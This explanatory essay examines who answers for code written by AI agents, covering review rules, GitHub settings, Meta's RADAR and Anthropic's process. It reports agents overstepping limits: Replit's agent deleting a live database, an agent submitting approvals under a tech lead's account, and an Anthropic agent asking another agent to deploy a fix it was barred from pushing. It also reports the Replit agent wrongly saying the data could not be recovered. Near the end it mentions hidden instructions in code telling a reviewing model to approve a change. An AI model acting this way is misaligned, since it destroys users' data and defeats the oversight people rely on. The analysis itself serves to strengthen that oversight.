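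Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, held the company responsible. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Replit began automatically separating test data from live data and barring the agent from live data during development. It also gave the agent access to its documentation on restoring data and started building a mode in which users can plan with the agent without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

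The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim about recovery. Masad said that users could restore a whole project with one click, so Lemkin could probably have recovered the data sooner if he had doubted the agent. That criticism doesn't apply to the deletion itself, which he had tried to prevent as clearly as the platform allowed.

Lemkin couldn't have predicted what the agent would do, as in Matthias's argument, but this didn't leave a responsibility gap. Replit had decided that development and live data would share a database, and its chief executive, Masad, accepted the consequences. It may have helped that Lemkin was a customer with a large audience, whereas Amazon was describing an error by its own staff. Masad's public apology didn't settle who would pay for such losses in future.

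The Replit case shows little about how responsibility diffuses among colleagues, because Lemkin had no colleagues checking the agent's work. Dramatic deletions are also more likely to reach the news than ordinary bugs. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) suggests that most failures look less dramatic, such as an agent adding a retry to a payment without a unique key. Nearly the same thing happened at Ana's shop. Restricting the agent's access to live data would not have prevented it, because the agent only had to propose a change that people then approved.

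### Whether failures are more frequent or harder to repair

Large systems often fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two such failures in November 2026. On 12 November, Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day. Microsoft's early explanation is that a network upgrade introduced a fault that had no effect until a later change exposed it. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights for more than four hours after a contractor's routine maintenance caused one router to flood others with traffic.

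Neither failure has been linked to AI. But the FAA had expanded an AI planning system to the whole country three days earlier, so anyone going by timing alone might have blamed it. Agents' share of failures can also be misleading. If agents write half of a company's changes and their work is as safe as people's, they will still write about half of the changes that fail.

The best-known comparison comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption was still associated with less stable delivery, which DORA defines as more deployments that fail and need immediate attention, or more unplanned deployments to fix faults that users have noticed. AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery, according to TechTarget (2025). Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey from June and July 2025, so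 it predates the agents of 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI makes a related argument, that AI magnifies a company's existing problems.

Google Cloud argues that AI increases the number of changes, which leads to instability in companies without strong automated tests and fast feedback. More changes would normally cause more failures without raising the share of deployments that fail. If this explanation is right, the extra volume must also make each deployment riskier, perhaps because reviewers have less time for each one. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, since companies in a hurry may both adopt AI sooner and break things more often.

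For an on-call engineer, the total number of failures matters as much as the rate. If the shop deploys 20 changes a day and one in 200 causes a page, there will be one page every ten days. At 40 changes a day, there will be one every five days, even if each change is as safe as before. Chidi will also have twice as many of the day's changes to search through. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to growth on this scale by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse deployments.

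*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more alarming figures from a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026, and 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

That number can be high even if AI is involved in few incidents, because a large company has many incidents and needs only one linked to AI to be counted. If a company had 16 incidents in six months and each had an independent 10% chance of involving AI-written code, the chance of at least one such incident would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The survey figure is therefore consistent with AI being involved in only a tenth of incidents, and it doesn't show that AI caused any of them.

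The leaders also estimated that their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. They reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. This is the closest the survey comes to Chidi's problem, but managers can only guess at how well their engineers understand code. The survey also didn't compare AI-generated code with code that people wrote.

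Data from actual builds is more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarises more than 22 million runs of automated checks in August 2026, using data from CircleCI, which sells the service that runs them. The main branch, a project's shared version of its code, was passing its checks more often after a five-year low, and developers were fixing it sooner when it broke. But automated checks caught these failures and showed which test had failed. At Ana's shop every check passed, so Chidi has to work backwards from customers' bank statements.

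Neither data set shows whether a production fault takes longer to diagnose when an agent wrote the code. To find out, a company could compare how long on-call engineers take to find the causes of faults of similar size and severity in agent-written and human-written code. It could also record whether the person who wrote or requested each change could explain it.

### Agents that help the on-call engineer

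While Chidi is still opening his laptop, an investigating agent could list the day's deployments, pick out the ones that touched payments and suggest which to reverse. It could also read all 14 files, which might partly make up for Ana not having read them. Microsoft's large total of incidents mitigated by agents is some evidence that they help, though it doesn't show how quickly engineers would have handled the same incidents alone.

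But an agent can also mislead the person it is supposed to help. The Amazon engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and Lemkin believed for a time that his data was gone. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said a hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact, had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. That figure has the same weakness as the 81%, since a single case at a company was enough for its leader to say yes.

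How much an agent helps probably depends on how easily the engineer can check what it reports. If it suggests restoring yesterday's version, Chidi can do that and see within minutes whether the double charges stop. But if it reports that only 40 customers paid twice, he may have to repeat the whole search to confirm that, and at 4 a.m. he is likely to accept the number. Like the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit, he could also overlook a second fault that the agent didn't mention.

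Responsibility for the repair then depends on the agent's settings. If the agent waits for approval, Chidi's name goes on a repair he may not understand, and he is more exposed to unfair blame than he was without the agent. If it acts by itself, he may wake to a system that has changed since the alarm, and whoever allowed the agent to act alone is best placed to answer for the change.

Chidi may also become worse at the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over industrial operators' routine work and leaves them with the rare, difficult failures, for which they now have less practice. The shop could counter this with drills on a copy of the payment service. In some, Chidi would work without the agent, and in others the agent would give him a wrong diagnosis so the shop could see how long he took to notice.

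## Ways to keep a named person responsible

Drills may help Chidi repair the payment service faster, but they won't stop the next faulty change from reaching customers. To prevent that, the shop needs someone to answer for an agent's change before it merges. Teams have tried requiring a second person's approval, naming a sponsor for each change, having senior engineers sign off, limiting how much one person can send for review, and asking for evidence or a label disclosing AI use. These measures usually put a name on the record, but getting that person to read the code is harder, and there is little evidence on which measures do it.

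### Why the requester and the agent count as one party

Separation of duties means dividing a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a finance department, one employee typically enters a payment and another releases it. A thief would then need an accomplice, and a mistake would go through only if both employees missed it.

GitHub applies the same principle to its own agent, Copilot. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who gave Copilot the task, so someone else must approve the change. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, this keeps a team's existing approval rules intact. Before the shop used agents, a rule requiring one approval meant that two people had dealt with each change. If Ana could approve what her agent wrote, the same rule would guarantee only one person.

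Ana and the agent count as one party because she chose the task, wants it finished and can tell the agent to redo any part of it. Nobody can hold the agent to account. The commit record also links the two, since each Copilot commit names the requester as co-author and links to a log of the agent's session, according to GitHub's *Application card*.

In its advice to large companies, GitHub calls the requester the first-line reviewer and says the approver shares responsibility for the result (GitHub). That is fair to both, but if each is responsible for the whole change, each can rely on the other to read it. The shop could divide the work more clearly by making Ana responsible for whether the agent did what she asked and nothing else, and Ben for whether the result is safe for the payment service.

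Unlike a second approval in finance, a second approval of an agent's code can lack an independent record to check against. An employee who releases a payment can usually compare it with an invoice that the person who entered the payment didn't write. Ben had only the agent's code and summary. Two people looking at the same information may miss the same fault, as pairs of students did in Skitka's simulated cockpit.

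Standards for the software supply chain, the route by which code reaches its users, focus mainly on attackers. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could win approval for harmless code and then add something dangerous just before the merge. The SLSA and in-toto standards help users verify where software came from. Farrag and Saber point out that these two standards can establish that a named identity carried out a step, but not that a person reviewed the change.

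### Settings that make the rule work

GitHub's rule for Copilot has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. A team that wants a second person to decide should therefore start by requiring at least one, and then close several gaps that GitHub leaves open unless someone changes the settings:

- Any colleague with write access can approve a change, unless the team requires approval from the owner of that code.
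- An approval can remain valid after the code changes. The team can have GitHub cancel old approvals, or require that someone other than the last person to push approves the latest version.
- Administrators can bypass the rules until the team applies the rules to them too.

People can also use an automated workflow to approve a change that no other user has reviewed. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but it let such approvals continue to count until an administrator switched them off, to avoid breaking existing workflows (GitHub, 2022).

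### Cases that strain the rule

A one-person team can't separate duties. If it requires one approval for Copilot's changes, nobody can give it, because GitHub doesn't count approval from the person who requested the change. The developer would have to use an administrator's exemption, drop the requirement or find an outside reviewer. Copilot can now review pull requests from its own cloud agent, and administrators can let Copilot's approvals count, but GitHub's announcement doesn't specify whether they can count for that agent's pull requests. If they can, GitHub would accept approval from the product that wrote the code but reject it from the only person who knows what the change was for. A record showing that the developer reviewed their own agent's work would be more honest.

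Two colleagues who approve each other's agent work can satisfy every setting and still give little protection, even without conspiring. Ana has a reason to review Ben's changes quickly if she hopes he will do the same for hers. The rule also gives them more to read. If each has an agent that produces five changes a week, and reading a change properly takes an hour, each must spend ten hours a week reading both sets. Reading only the other's changes would halve that time, but then nobody could explain a change from the requester's side. A third colleague could discourage careless approvals by choosing one merged change at random each week and asking both of them to explain it.

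Submitting agent code under a human name is less of a problem than it seems, because someone else still has to approve it. If Ana runs an agent on her laptop and opens the pull request from her own account, the record doesn't show the agent's involvement, but GitHub treats her as the author, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. The danger is greater if another supplier's agent has its own account, because Ana could then look like an independent reviewer of work she had requested.

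Separation fails completely when an agent uses the approver's account, as happened at Bashi AI. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Manji's paper, reports that an agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave on the engineers' changes while the two-person rule was in force. Pipeline Mag recommends giving agents separate identities and keeping them away from the protection settings, rather than relying on more careful reviewing. Separate accounts would have shown which approvals came from the agent, but they wouldn't have led anybody to read the code, so the company would still have needed to decide whether an agent's approval was good enough.

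It can also be unclear who the requester is. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic describes sessions in which one person asks for a feature, a designer adjusts it and an engineer finishes it, all by instructing the same agent. If a rule barred only the person who started the session from approving the work, the other two could approve work they had directed. The rule would need to cover everyone who had given the agent instructions.

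Some suppliers don't apply this kind of separation to their own products. Reid_Greer reported in *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs* that Cursor's approval agent wasn't approving changes by Cursor's cloud agent. Cursor treated this as a fault and changed the product.

There is weak evidence that GitHub's rule brings in more reviewers. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written changes merged in May and early June 2026. People had reviewed 78.3% of Copilot's changes but only 33.3% of Claude Code's. However, Cursor had the highest rate, at 87.5%, so GitHub's rule can't be the whole explanation. The way requesters' comments were counted could also explain part of the gap.

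### Sponsors, sign-off, limits, evidence and labels

A second approval doesn't ensure that the requester has understood the change or that the approver has time to understand it, so teams use other measures for both.

| Measure | What it compels | Explanation for careless approval that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Named sponsor | One person agrees to answer for the change, including after it merges | Shared responsibility |
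| Senior sign-off | An experienced engineer approves the change | None directly, but it may supply missing knowledge |
| Limits on size and on open changes | Requesters divide their work, or wait before sending more | Overload |
| Evidence before review | The requester shows what they tested and understood | Shared responsibility, and reliance on the machine if the evidence doesn't come from the agent |
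| Disclosure label | The requester reveals that AI was involved | Shared responsibility, if the label stops reviewers from assuming that the requester knows the code |

If a change has a sponsor, Chidi has someone to wake. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, whoever merges a change is responsible for it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) states this rule in the heading "You land it, you own it". Meta's trial suggests that naming a reviewer gets a review started sooner, but it didn't show that the reviewer read more carefully.

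The easiest way to undermine a sponsorship rule is to have software fill in the sponsor's name. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's chat channels, can watch for bug reports, propose fixes and tag the engineer who last touched that code. Tagging is a sensible way to find someone who knows the code, but if it also made that engineer the sponsor, they would have to answer for a change they had neither requested nor read. A sponsor should therefore have to accept the role, preferably before anyone else starts reviewing. They should also understand the change, so Ana would qualify only if she could explain the new payment key without asking the agent.

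Senior sign-off, which Amazon says it never introduced for AI-assisted changes, moves work to people who are already busy. If two senior engineers split the changes from eight colleagues who each send five a week, each senior engineer has 20 to approve. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week on review. That would allow nine minutes per change. Junior engineers might also check less because someone more experienced will look later.

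Teams can avoid some of this by choosing approvers for what they know. For example, a code owner must approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. That person has a limited area to understand and doesn't have to approve unrelated work just because of their rank.

Limiting the size of changes is the most direct remedy for overload, and the Cisco study gives some support for keeping them below a few hundred lines. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's review tool found an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 problems per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than ten per 1,000 lines in the small ones. Either small changes have more problems for their length or the tool misses more in large ones. So splitting a large change wouldn't remove its problems,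 though it could make them easier to find.

A requester can get around a size limit by having an agent split one large change into ten small ones that make sense only together. A limit on open changes guards against this. If Ana could have only three changes waiting for review, she couldn't send a fourth until colleagues had dealt with one, and she might help clear the queue by reviewing theirs. The team should keep the size limit too, or she could put more into each change. Neither limit would necessarily have stopped the edit that broke the payment key, which may have been only one line long.

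Asking for evidence before review puts the work back on the requester. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* distinguishes correct changes from reviewable ones. Even an unfinished change can be easy to review if its author explains its purpose, its risks and what is still uncertain, whereas a correct change can be hard to review if nobody has explained it. The Claude Code team sometimes prepares a separate explanation of a complex change so that others can review it.

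An agent can write the explanation too, so the best evidence is something the reviewer can test. Ana could supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and Ben could run it. Ben could learn more about whether Ana understood the change by talking with her for five minutes. Both take time, so a team might reserve them for code that handles money or customers' data.

Disclosure labels take little effort to add, but they mostly describe how somebody produced the code. Ana could label her change honestly without having read it, or remove the label from a change she had studied line by line. Applying labels automatically can also make them less informative. Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author* describes an April 2026 change that made Microsoft's code editor name Copilot as a co-author by default whenever it detected AI-generated code, including short completions. A reviewer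 who saw that label couldn't tell whether AI had finished one line or written 14 files.

### What a required click can show

All of these measures eventually depend on somebody clicking a button, and clicking takes the same effort whether or not the person has read anything. On GitHub, the click can even come before the reading. By default, the workflows that run automated checks don't start on Copilot's changes until a person with write access approves them, because workflows may have access to secrets such as passwords. GitHub asks that person to inspect the change first, but reviewers may click before reading it because they want to know whether the tests pass.

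A high approval rate doesn't prove that clicks have become automatic, though people often cite it as evidence. Vidmar (2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and concludes that approval had become a reflex. That may be true, but if 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would have approved just as many. A better measure is how often users approved harmful requests.

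Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, audited one open-source team by having AI agents derive 57 checks from reviewers' past comments and apply them to about 500 merged pull requests. The agents found around 700 issues, 71% of which neither people nor review bots had raised. About 92% of the pull requests had exactly one human reviewer, so reviewers could rarely have been leaving the work to another person. Even so, the typical reviewer raised only about 20% of the issues in the changes they handled.

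The team may not have lost much by this. People raised 43% of the issues that needed judgement but only 5% of those that an automated check could have caught, which is a reasonable use of limited attention. Cate also traced 345 of the unraised issues and found that later fixes had touched 20 of them, compared with about 17 expected for other new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, and AI agents did most of the judging. Still, these findings are a reason not to treat every missed comment as a failure of responsibility.

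A team could learn more about its reviewers by occasionally planting faults in the changes they review, with their agreement, and withdrawing those changes before they merge. Anthropic's security engineers similarly test new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes. Human reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully than usual, but that would be a welcome side effect.

### The rules of open-source projects

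Some open-source maintainers have adopted formal policies to deal with strangers who send AI-written changes and may never return. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement, and 51%, or about 60, required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Hora and colleagues later studied 281 policies and found a similar pattern of permission with conditions.

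The Linux kernel and LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, hold contributors responsible for AI-generated code in different ways. In early 2026, the kernel's guidance barred AI tools from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person submitting the code had to review it, add that line themselves and take full responsibility. LLVM required contributors to read everything an AI tool had written before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it.

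The kernel's signature is legally significant, but a careless contributor can add it as quickly as Ben can approve 14 files. Meeting LLVM's requirement without understanding the code is harder, provided that reviewers ask questions and contributors don't pass them to the agent. Neither project can observe whether contributors have read the code.

Chen and colleagues found that adopting an explicit AI policy was associated with more disclosure, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. One would expect more disclosure if people follow the rules. The other associations are harder to interpret, because a project might adopt a policy and start reviewing more strictly for the same reason, such as a wave of poor submissions.

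Strict rules can also keep useful people out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up almost half of the contributors to popular projects but made under 2% of the commits. Extra requirements therefore affect many people to control a small part of the code. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues of contributors whose changes had not been accepted, about 30% said the experience had discouraged them. Some of them might have become maintainers that a project needs later.

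### How Anthropic divides the decision

Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's merged code and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Several agents review each pull request, each looking for a particular kind of problem, and they must write a proof that a finding is valid. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic makes the model that reviews its code and sells the review tool, so it has an interest in good results.

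In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". According to the company's customer guide, the AI's findings don't approve or block a change by themselves, and a code owner must still approve it (Anthropic).

By July, Anthropic had made an exception for some of its own code. Cat Wu told Willison that a code owner still manually reviewed all the most critical changes to Claude Code, but Claude alone reviewed some changes to its outer layers. The team had started with humans reviewing everything, then stopped human review of particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue there. In October, Wang said the aim was to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. A classifier now sorts changes by risk, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026)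 reports that human approval depends on the risk.

Clinton writes that Anthropic logs the reasoning behind every automated approval, and that people later review a sample weighted towards risky changes. Some codebases still require human approval throughout.

An incident at Anthropic shows why that approval can matter. The company has an agent that investigates alerts but isn't allowed to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped this. The agents' separate permissions gave little protection once one could make requests of the other. Clinton concluded that instructions aren't enough and that limits should apply to an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents.

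The results so far look good. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%, so on-call engineers may not have had less work. The models also changed during this period, and a team can repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. Clinton adds that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, so other safeguards would still be needed to catch the rest.

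paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a different company's or developer's model is not needed to make the point in theory, but the numbers are striking: a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. Clinton argues that Anthropic's narrowly focused agents don't share blind spots. Separate tasks probably help, but agents built on one model could still misunderstand the same code in the same way. paddo's numbers don't settle this, because a second review by Claude might also have found some of the 29 bugs.

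InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team also holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Few programmers have ever understood the whole of a large program, but an engineer who merges a change after 50 rounds between agents owns the result without necessarily having followed how the agents reached it.

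### Naming someone without giving them time

All of these measures can settle whom to blame without making anyone better able to prevent a failure. After a year of growth like Meta's, Ben would have time to read only about six of his 15 weekly changes properly. Making him the named approver for all 15 wouldn't give him time for the other nine. If one of those nine failed, managers could easily blame him, which would put him in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

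In the survey by Dorner and colleagues, 47% of developers expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less. Some thought they would have to check the AI's review as well as the code. Dorner and colleagues warn that people may remain formally accountable while tools that can't bear responsibility take over part of the evaluation.

Naming a person can still help if that person is free to refuse to approve a change. Ben could approve the six changes he had read and leave the other nine in the queue. His manager would then have to find another reviewer, accept a delay or ask Ana to send less. If Ben approves all 15, nobody else can see the shortage of review time. But few people will refuse if their manager criticises them for every delay, so the shop would have to protect review time and treat an honest refusal as part of the job.

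What a team does after a failure also matters. According to Cat Wu, when Anthropic reviews an incident, the team looks at the changes that caused it and asks how to improve the automated review so that it would catch them. At the shop, Ben should have to explain what he read in his four minutes of review, and whoever gave him so much to approve should have to explain why he had so little time.

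## Letting low-risk changes through without human approval

If Ben has time to read only six of his 15 weekly changes, the shop could stop asking him to approve the other nine. Software could check the harmless changes, and someone could be responsible for the rules that define "harmless". Meta has let hundreds of thousands of changes through this way, and a few teams no longer require human review of any change. Meta's automatically reviewed changes have caused few problems, but the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause any.

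### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta created RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because the amount of new code had grown beyond what its reviewers could handle. Adams and colleagues describe it as a funnel in which a change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from scripts that make the same edit everywhere. Engineers vet such a script once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without checking each one with AI. Other scripts use a language model, so their output varies and RADAR checks every change. A third group comes from RACER, a Meta agent that follows runbooks. A runbook is a stored list of instructions for one type of task, such as deleting code that no longer runs.

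A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, people reverted or rejected few of its changes, and it landed a minimum number of changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter tests unsupervised.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one in 100 of a runbook's changes caused an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 in a row caused none. A low rejection rate is also weak evidence if reviewers approved the earlier changes without reading them.

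RADAR won't approve changes to open-source code, code that needs extra reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on companies' financial reporting.

The remaining changes get a risk score for how likely each is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the score, which used facts such as how many files a change touched, how well its author knew them and whether they belonged to a critical service. How low the score must be to skip human approval depends on the source.

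| Source of the change | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% of changes |
| A runbook or other AI bot that isn't on the approved list | Safest 20% |
| A runbook on the approved list, with a strong safety record | Safest 50% |

Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the score filters out almost nothing, and relies on the next stage instead.

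At that stage an AI reviewer reads the code and classifies each edit as a safe or risky type. Safe types include formatting, documentation, extra logging and the removal of dead code. Possible bugs, security holes and large structural changes count as risky. The reviewer can approve the change only if every edit is of a safe type and its own confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

An approved change from a bot waits for a set time, then lands unless a person rejects it. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook keep any one runbook from flooding the codebase.

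RADAR puts changes written by people through two tests. If a change passes the first, its author can ship it immediately and have a colleague review the code afterwards. If it also passes the stricter second test, RADAR can waive the later review too. The author must belong to an on-call rotation, which excludes people who don't help run the software.

Suppose a runbook deletes a function that formats addresses for parcel labels, because no other code seems to call it. The runbook is on the approved list and the code isn't excluded. The change scores at the 34th percentile, low enough for an approved runbook but too high for any other bot. The AI reviewer classes it as dead-code removal with a confidence of 9. Nobody objects during the delay, and the change lands without anyone reading it.

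Ana's change would probably still have gone to Ben. Because she opened it herself, it would have needed to be among the safest 5% to skip human approval, and a change to 14 files in a payment service is unlikely to qualify. RADAR could have helped only by leaving Ben fewer other changes to review.

### Why low incident rates don't prove that the system is safe

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" less than with human review, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

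RADAR is designed to select changes that are unlikely to fail, so these changes would have had fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Their incident and revert rates are therefore not strong evidence that software reviews them better than people do.

Meta's older risk model shows how large this effect can be. When Abreu and colleagues tested it on past changes, the half it rated riskier contained 84.6% of the changes that had caused severe faults. Suppose a company lands 10,000 changes and 100 of them cause incidents. With a model about as good as Meta's, roughly 85 of those 100 would be in the riskier half and 15 in the safer half. Now suppose the company stops human review of the safer half, and incidents there double.

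| | Incidents in the safer 5,000 changes | Incidents in the riskier 5,000 changes | Safer half's rate as a share of the riskier half's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| Nobody reviews the safer half | 30 | 85 | 35% |

Ending review has done real damage in this example, yet the unreviewed changes still look almost three times as safe as the others.

Meta's figure of a fiftieth is far lower than either percentage, but RADAR also selects changes much more strictly than this example does. Suppose the changes it selects would cause 0.1 incidents per 10,000 with human review and 0.2 without, while other changes cause 10. The ratio would be a fiftieth even though removing human review had doubled the incidents. Across 331,720 changes, that would mean about seven incidents instead of three. Meta might reasonably accept the extra incidents to avoid hundreds of thousands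 of reviews, but it would need to know that skipping review had caused them.

Another weakness of the published rates is that they cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. Some of these may have landed after a person approved them, but any that never landed couldn't have caused an incident. If none of them landed, and the rates for other changes count only landed ones, RADAR's revert rate would be about half that of other changes, not a third.

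Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that their figures don't establish cause. They also report that experts examined every incident by hand, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of the incidents. That finding bears more directly than the figures on whether skipping human review lets through preventable incidents, though it is hard to judge in hindsight what a careful colleague would have noticed.

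The paper is less convincing on how far Meta can safely loosen its rules. Meta moved a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that the results didn't get worse. But it gives the same overall ratios for the whole period, without separate figures for before and after the move. The changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles matter here because the old rule would have sent them to a person.

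A randomized trial would settle much of this. Meta could take the changes that RADAR was ready to approve and send a random one in ten to human reviewers, without telling them that RADAR had passed those changes. It could compare the rates of incidents and reverts in the two groups, counting each change in its original group whatever the reviewer decided. Incidents may be too rare to give a quick answer, so reverts would probably be more useful at first. Meta could also check what the reviewers found, since they may prevent problems that would never have become incidents.

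### The case for ending most human review

Monperrus wants to go much further than Meta. He says code review has four goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. He doubts that people can keep up with agents' code, and he argues that agents can now meet all four goals more cheaply. For routine changes, he argues, the costs of human review already exceed its benefits.

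His evidence that agents can find defects is weaker than his evidence that they can write code. He points out that agents solve more than 80% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source projects. But an agent doing those tasks is given a report of the fault, while a reviewer has to find faults without one.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested that ability in ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged 2,180 pieces of code written by agents, half of them wrong. On average the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

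This was a hard test because agents had already submitted all of the wrong code as finished, so many of the obvious mistakes were presumably gone. Cuadron and Gupta also didn't give the same code to people, who might have done no better. Still, Monperrus's proposal depends on agents catching the faults that other agents leave behind, which these models did badly.

Feedback from outside did help. In the same study, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. They completed 51% of the chains when left alone, and 59% when they were told after each failed request that something was wrong, but not what, and were allowed one repair. A person could have given the same feedback by running the software and seeing it fail, without reading any code, which supports Monperrus's view that people need not read everything.

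Cate's audit suggests that people and bots find partly different things. People raised 43% of the judgement issues, and people and bots together raised 75%, so the bots must have raised at least 32% that no person had mentioned. The published figures don't show how much of the human reviewers' 43% the bots also raised, so without those reviewers the team could have missed anywhere from almost none to more than half of the issues that review caught.

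### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

*The Specification as Quality Gate* uses the theory of combined estimators to explain why it matters that similar models share blind spots. Two reviewers who err independently will rarely miss the same fault. As their errors become more alike, the chance that both miss a fault rises towards the chance that a single reviewer would miss it.

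Monperrus's remedy is to require several models to agree. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested part of this idea on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The model that had produced the material reviewed it twice, each time in a fresh session, and found 42.7% of the errors. When a model from a different developer did one of the two reviews instead, the share found rose to 56.7%.

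The gain may have come from the second model's ability rather than its difference from the first. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. Song also cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If this continues, adding a second reviewing model will give less protection as models improve, though there will also be fewer errors to catch.

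Review by a different model can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but couldn't run it.

| Who wrote the solution | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
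| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired three solutions and broke three others. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three and broke 13. Yet Codex improved its own solutions considerably, so a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. A team choosing a reviewing model should therefore test the pair it plans to use, in the order it plans to use them. The exact figures won't carry over to the team's own work, because contest problems are short and self-contained and both models are now out of date.

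A reviewing model has another weakness, even when it comes from a different supplier. Somebody could hide instructions in a comment or a variable name, telling the model to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. It matters most for projects that accept code from strangers.

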